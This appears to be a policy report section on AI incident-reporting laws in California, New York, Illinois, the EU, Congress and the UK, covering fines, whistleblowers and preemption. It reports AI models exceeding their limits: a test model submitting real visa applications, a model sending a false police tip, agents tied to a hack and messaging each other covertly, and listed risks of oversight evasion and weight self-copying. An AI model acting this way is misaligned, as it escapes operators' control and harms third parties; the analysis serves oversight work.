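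A 2001 Danish law exempted aviation staff from punishment for most mistakes they reported and made it an offense not to report them. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg writes in *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control* that controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the immunity from that of the duty to report, and some of the extra reports were surely trivial. But such a large increase suggests that controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported.

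The argument that punishment suppresses reports is therefore good when the punishment is for the mistake, but much weaker when it is for failing to report. SB 53 fines developers for failing to report, but a developer also has to consider that Cal OES can pass its report to the Attorney General, who might sue under other laws.

Suppose a report raises the chance of a $50 million lawsuit by ten percentage points. The expected cost of reporting is $5 million, five times California's maximum fine for failing to report. The state could raise that fine or reduce the legal risk of reporting, for instance by promising not to seek penalties for an inadvertent failure that the developer reported on time and that hurt nobody. Regulators already do something like this informally. NYDFS must consider a company's good faith and cooperation when it sets a penalty, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for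 cooperating after it learned of their investigation.

Aviation's confidentiality would be harder to copy. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one a report described. Confidential reporting would suit individual engineers better than companies. A body with no power to punish could collect engineers' accounts of near misses at every developer and publish the patterns without naming anyone. These accounts would supplement the companies' own duty to report, just as pilots' confidential reports supplement mandatory accident reporting.

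### The arithmetic of staying silent

A company that cares only about money will not report if the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) is less than it saves by staying silent. The following figures are for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, with assumed detection chances of 10% and 50% because nobody knows the real ones.

| Unreported incident | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Expected fine at 50% detection |
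|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| California, New York and Illinois, first violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| California, New York and Illinois, later violation | $7 million | $700,000 | $3.5 million |
| EU, at 3% of revenue | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |

California's maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the state can fine, but 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue, for the company in the table. The EU's maximum is a percentage of revenue, so it grows with the company and deters large developers much better.

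Suppose hiding an incident would save this company $10 million by avoiding a short product delay. The state fines would be too small to deter it even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the saving if the chance of detection were above 1.7%. The European Commission would probably not impose the maximum for one late report, but a tenth of it, $60 million, would still outweigh the saving if the chance of detection were above 17%.

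State fines matter more when a developer saves little by not reporting. If a report would cost only $250,000 in lawyers' time and bad publicity, California's maximum fine would outweigh that cost at a 25% chance of detection, and the three states' combined fines for a first violation would do so at just over 8%.

Daily penalties would also help. NHTSA can treat each day of a failure to report as a separate violation, and NYDFS's rule counts a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period as a violation. SB 53 sets its limit per violation without expressly counting each day. If California could charge $1 million a day, a developer that failed to report for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million. At a 50% chance of detection, that maximum fine would have an expected value of $15 million, more than the $10 million saved.

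The calculation counts only fines. A developer caught hiding an incident might also lose customers and staff or face lawsuits, and Uber's $148 million settlement was far larger than any fine in the state AI laws. Some of those losses would follow an honest report too, so only the additional losses from hiding the incident deter concealment. Cruise's experience suggests that these can be large, because officials who feel misled stop trusting the company on everything else.

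### Who would reveal an unreported incident

Several small chances of detection can combine into a decent one. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of revealing an incident, an auditor 10% and a victim 30%, all independently. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 43%. If the incident has no victim, the chance falls to 19%, and if there is also no auditor, it falls to 10%.

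Employees are therefore especially important for incidents that outsiders cannot see. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee covered by California's labor law from retaliation for telling the authorities that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, but is protected even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and can sue for damages over any retaliation.

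Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents are also protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, update them monthly on those concerns, and inform the company's board every quarter.

The gaps are serious, though:

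- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. Outside evaluators have none either.
- It is unclear which employees count as responsible for managing the risk. The term might cover anyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.
- An employee without that role who sees a danger but no violation gets no protection from SB 53. Even those with the role must be worried about a danger that meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk.
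- An employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but needs reasonable cause for protection against retaliation. If the company discovers who sent an honest but poorly supported report, the sender may have no claim under SB 53.
- The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident.

The exclusion of contractors and evaluators is the easiest of these to fix. It goes against the advice California received from Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended legal safe harbors for outside evaluators and clear whistleblower protections.

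SB 53 does not offer rewards to whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, but only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. Under the same terms, someone who revealed a single violation of SB 53 would get nothing, because the maximum fine is exactly $1 million. Even if the state waived the threshold, the largest possible reward would be $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who might never work at a leading AI company again.

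Audits can uncover incidents that employees haven't disclosed, but only if the auditors ask about them. The NYDFS examiners asked Residential Mortgage Services about its incident notices, and the company told them about the break-in. The annual audits that Illinois will require don't have to cover incident reporting. For less money than an examination, a state could write to each registered developer once a year and ask for a list of the incidents it had investigated and decided not to report. Officials could then check those decisions, and a false answer would be stronger evidence of concealment than a missing report.

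Victims are the most independent source, and regulators need a way to connect what victims notice with what a developer knows. In the Cruise case, the injured woman, the police and the car's cameras all provided evidence of a crash at a known time and place. A person whose computer was attacked by an AI agent may have only a list of internet addresses. If developers had to keep records of the addresses their agents used, a regulator could compare those records with the victim's list, making it much harder for a company to deny that its model was responsible.

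## Proposals since the 2026 incidents in Washington, Sacramento and London

Two bills in Congress would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, and a third would require incident reports and let the government shut models down. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. California officials want to cut the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and a House of Commons committee wants to make reporting mandatory in the UK. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

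The two bills with detailed reporting rules compare as follows.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that Commerce designates, mainly for their capabilities | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Dangerous behavior or capabilities, theft of weights, some near misses | California's four kinds of incident, but compromised weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt |
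| Deadline | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Commerce, which alerts congressional leaders within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum fine | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Notice before training | No | No |
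| Displaces state reporting laws | No | Yes, at least new ones |

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (GovInfo, 2026) on June 25, 2026, nearly four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers the duty covers. Commerce would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, so the duty could cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, such as most of the Claude models released in 2026. But nobody would have to report anything until Commerce had finished, and it did not finish the reporting rule under Biden's order in almost 15 months.

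Developers would have to report:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems
- theft of model weights, attempted thefts with a credible chance of success, and a model's own attempts to copy its weights elsewhere
- capabilities that could materially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction
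- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety
- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming serious

The items on capabilities make this bill very different from the state laws, because a developer could have to report a model that has caused no harm. If a company finished training a model on April 2, and tests on April 20 showed that it could attack industrial systems on an unprecedented scale, the report would be due by April 27, even if the company did not plan to release the model until July. Officials would still get no notice before training, but they could learn about a dangerous model while only the developer's staff were using it.

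Unusually, the near-miss clause excludes incidents that the developer's own safeguards stopped. Suppose an agent obtains a hospital's password and fails to get in only because the hospital happened to change it that morning. The developer would have to report this if a break-in would have posed a serious risk to public safety. If the developer's own software had blocked the agent, the clause would not apply, although the attempt itself might be reportable as an effort to gain unauthorized access. The exclusion leaves out cases where safeguards worked as planned, but it may also leave out cases where four safeguards failed and the fifth worked, which officials would probably want to know about.

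Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas and impose fines. A report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $60 million, compared with $1 million in California.

In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed the bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as its only sponsor. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, praised the bill for giving the government insight into dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate", according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

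### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a much broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the hack. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, had given developers 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

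The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes the largest gap in California's definition by covering thefts of weights and losses of control even when no one is hurt. In the earlier example, a company discovers on March 10, 2027 that an intruder has opened the files containing its best model's weights. Its report would be due on March 13 under this bill, March 15 under the EU's Code of Practice and March 17 under Moran's bill.

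If at least one of the models exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack as a loss of control by July 23, three days after connecting the hack to its test.

The bill also lets the government fine any frontier developer that fails to report an incident, whereas the states can fine only large ones.

Registration would apply only to developers that have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, so a start-up with almost no revenue would still be exempt. Registered developers would have to file a statement every year naming their owners, offices and contacts, and would be fined $10,000 for each day they operated without a valid one. As in New York, the statement would not cover training runs.

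The bill's main weakness is its compute threshold, which Commerce could raise but not lower. Officials must consider improvements in training efficiency when they set the threshold, but those improvements are a reason to lower it. Anthropic's December disclosure adds to the concern, because the bill would not cover incidents involving most of the company's 2026 models. The sponsors could let Commerce lower the threshold by deleting a few words.

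### Incident reports and emergency shutdowns

On the same day, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply with such orders, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that Homeland Security would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither account mentions a requirement to give notice before training.

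Combining a power to stop a model with a reporting duty makes sense, because the power is of little use if officials do not know what the model has done. But the bill conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce secretary a similar power and make that power the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer that received an order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

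### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

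The Super Intelligence Force, the task force on advanced AI that President Trump had announced days earlier, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

The demand probably has no legal force on its own. Congress has not passed a law requiring these reports, and the California governor's office describes Washington's approach as voluntary. Companies hoping for government contracts might comply anyway, but one with something to hide could say nothing. Trump could try to make the demand binding through the Defense Production Act, as Biden did for training runs, though he would face the same legal objection.

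Three federal agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) also published voluntary guidance, which is more precise. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set up. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies ask developers to save evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and find the root cause before restarting a system. They also set up channels for developers to report near misses.

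Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident under this definition. Moran's bill would cover the episode only if leaving the practice environment counted as circumventing a safeguard, since filling out a public form is hardly unauthorized access. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so Anthropic could argue either way. SB 53 would not require a report, because the model injured nobody and does not seem to have deceived Anthropic.

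Another episode that Anthropic disclosed shows that a short deadline does not ensure prompt notice if the developer detects the incident late. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. If, for example, the model sent the tip on July 15 and Anthropic found it on September 25, a report on September 28 would have met a 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery, even though 75 days had passed since the tip. A duty to monitor what agents do during tests would have helped the police more than a shorter deadline.

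In February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which died in the Utah Senate, also covered child safety and whistleblowers' lawsuits, so the White House may have objected mainly to parts other than incident reporting.

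### California's plan

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, issued in November by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 48 hours. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts. CalMatters reported that Governor Newsom, in his September order, had asked how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including events like the summer's hacks.

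The 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's 72 hours, but SB 53's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, while New York's runs from a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Unless legislators also adopt New York's trigger, a report in California could be due less than a day before the same report in New York.

The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Auditors would need a state license, and the state might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers.

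The plan does not call for a notice before each training run, but it could give the state similar information. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies would undergo independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. Auditors testing a model during training would know about the run. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials might learn of a run from an auditor, though perhaps only after it had started.

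Developers would also have to disclose how much of their compute they use to automate AI development. The state wants the power to cap this use because it worries about models designing their own successors without human input. A company with 500,000 chips that used 100,000 of them to run AI research agents would report 20%. If the figure rose to 50% in the next report, officials would have good reason to ask what had changed, even if the company had not trained a new model. The main difficulty is deciding what to count, since the same agent might work on both training methods and unrelated tasks, such as a billing page.

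All of this needs legislation, and legislators return on December 7. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. That is enough to pass an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

### Whether Congress would displace the state laws

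Moran's bill would leave the state reporting duties in place. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting.

The word "new" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect. The laws of California, New York and Illinois would then survive, but California could not adopt its 48-hour deadline. It could also mean any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones, which would threaten the existing laws too. The first reading fits the wording better, but the second fits the sponsors' stated aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

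On either reading, Section 9 would stop states from filling gaps in the federal duty. Section 9 covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California could not require a report about an escaped model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the federal government would not require one either. This is hard to defend, since only the model's developer benefits from the lack of a reporting requirement.

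In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that failed to file them. States could also keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers, such as those California sued OpenAI under. But only attorneys general would have the right to receive the reports, so an emergency agency like Cal OES would depend on them to pass the reports on.

The sponsors are now rewriting this part. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would make Section 9 a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the sponsors had not released the full text.

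Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that under a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose engineers have strong evidence of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, and an internal review confirms it at 9 a.m. on Friday. A federal report would be due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline and courts took "discovering" to mean confirmation, the state report would not be due until 9 a.m. on Sunday, despite the shorter time limit. The simplest solution would be to let states add to the federal duty without replacing any part of it.

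The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for small companies. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. Those requirements conflict, but California, New York and Illinois require nearly identical incident reports. The objection would be somewhat stronger if California widened its definition of an incident and the others did not, because staff would then have to judge each event against different tests. Even then, a company could report to all three states whenever an event met the widest definition.

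Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal law that did this would give companies most of the consistency they want, and courts could resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The state reporting duties remain in place, and Butler argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

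The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so unless it acts by then, sponsors will have to reintroduce all three bills. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need votes from at least a few dozen Republicans. The FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor is a Republican, which may help, but the White House will be less likely to accept a version that protects stronger state laws.

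### A Commons committee and the British government

The UK has no law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. In *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, published in November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in the country's safeguards.

According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee based its case largely on what people in the industry told it. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges its own compliance. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to examine models, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation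 and has no legal right to be told about incidents.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to pause high-risk training and testing. The regulator would need to know about training runs in advance, so a notice like the EU's would be a natural part of the bill. SCL's summary does not mention such a notice, or a deadline or fine for incident reports.

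Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and an independent regulator in September. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that OpenAI also supports mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers, and adds that such rules could help companies that can afford to comply. That concern is fair for expensive testing but weaker for short incident reports, which cost very little.

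Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On November 30, he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

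The committee also wants international cooperation on incident reporting, but says that pursuing it must not delay safeguards at home. The committee has the better argument, because a British reporting duty would not hinder an international one, and Britain would negotiate from a stronger position if it already had a working system to offer as a model.

### Independent investigations and shared lessons

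Most of these proposals concern how quickly a developer must tell officials about an incident. GovAI's September brief gives more attention to what happens afterward, calling for independent investigations, follow-up checks and shared lessons. It also proposes covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would end the argument over whether the EU's duty applies to tests.

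Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could order an extra independent assessment after a critical safety incident, but only at a developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The developer would hire the assessor, who would need a federal license. Moran's bill would let Commerce issue subpoenas, but only to find out whether a developer has broken the reporting law. In California, Cal OES would investigate and draw lessons after each emergency shutdown, according to UA.News. That rule would not cover an incident that ended before anyone ordered a shutdown, like the Hugging Face hack.

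The proposals pay even less attention to sharing lessons. The FRONTIER Act provides for an anonymized annual report to Congress and the president, starting in 2028. An annual report is far too slow for a flaw that several developers may share. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and with a one-page warning, staff at other companies could have looked for the same thing. Commerce could send such a warning within days without naming the company or describing its model.

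GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Without these, an independent investigator may not know whom to investigate.

### Would officials receive too many reports?

A wider definition will bring officials more reports, and an important one could be lost among them. BSA raised this objection to South Korea's draft rule, and it applies at least as well to Moran's bill, whose clause on dangerous behavior sets no minimum level of harm.

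Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and in one task in a million an agent tries to get around a safeguard. The developer would have ten reportable events a day, or 3,650 a year. Most would be trivial, such as a coding agent editing a file it was told to leave alone. Five developers of that size would send Commerce more than 18,000 reports a year.

California's current law avoids this problem by requiring harm in most cases, but it also did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The federal guidance on control incidents is a better compromise. It covers only "significant" uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls. "Significant" is open to argument, but the definition would exclude the edited file and include the visa applications or an attack on another company. The FRONTIER Act could use this definition for loss of control, which it currently leaves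 undefined.

Near misses are harder to limit, because by definition they cause no harm. They are still worth collecting because, as Hoefer argues, they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists uses for the information, such as discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. The study draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

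A sensible rule for AI would require developers to report each serious near miss promptly and the minor ones in a quarterly table. In the example above, the developer would send Commerce four tables a year instead of 3,650 reports. A sudden rise in one type of near miss would also be easier to notice in a table than in thousands of separate reports.

The evidence from hospitals also suggests that underreporting is more common than overreporting. Commerce can raise a threshold if it receives too many reports, but it cannot learn from what developers don't report.

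### Leaks, lawsuits and the first few hours

A good incident report may explain how an intruder reached a model's weights or how an agent escaped its test environment, and another attacker could use the same method before the company has fixed the weakness. Under Moran's bill, up to ten members of Congress could hear about an urgent incident within two days of Commerce receiving the report.

Both bills are meant to limit the risk. Moran's bill exempts reports from federal and state disclosure laws. The FRONTIER Act restricts incident reports to officials who need to see them, but its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only independent assessments. Other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would protect parts of an incident report, though an explicit exemption would be safer. Officials could also tell Congress that a theft had occurred without passing on technical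 details.

Companies worry about lawsuits as well as leaks. Hoefer notes that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which would help a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer. One long-standing suggestion is a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed this in 2024, and GovAI wants governments to pilot it.

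Moran's bill includes a strong version of this protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting law. They could still use it to prevent or reduce a danger. The developer would remain liable for the incident if someone proved the case with other evidence. In the earlier example, this rule would remove much of the $5 million that filing a report added to the company's expected legal costs.

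But the ban on using reports to regulate may go too far. If six reports described agents escaping through the same kind of flaw, Commerce could presumably warn everyone about it. A developer might still challenge a permanent rule requiring it to fix the flaw, arguing that the rule came from its own report. A narrower safe harbor would keep reports out of lawsuits but let regulators use them to write rules.

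The last objection is that reporting distracts staff during an emergency. The people who understand an incident best are also the ones trying to stop it, and an early account will probably contain mistakes. This is a good argument against requiring a root-cause analysis within three days, but a weak one against requiring a few facts. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill requires a company to report only what it knows when it files, then supplement the report as it learns more. His office presents this as a way to encourage good-faith reporting.

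In the example of the stolen weights, the developer could write a first notice of three sentences: an outsider opened the files containing its best model's weights, it has cut off the access, and it does not yet know whether anything was copied. Someone not working on the emergency could write that in ten minutes. Officials could then warn hospitals and banks while the engineers kept working, and the full report could follow weeks later.
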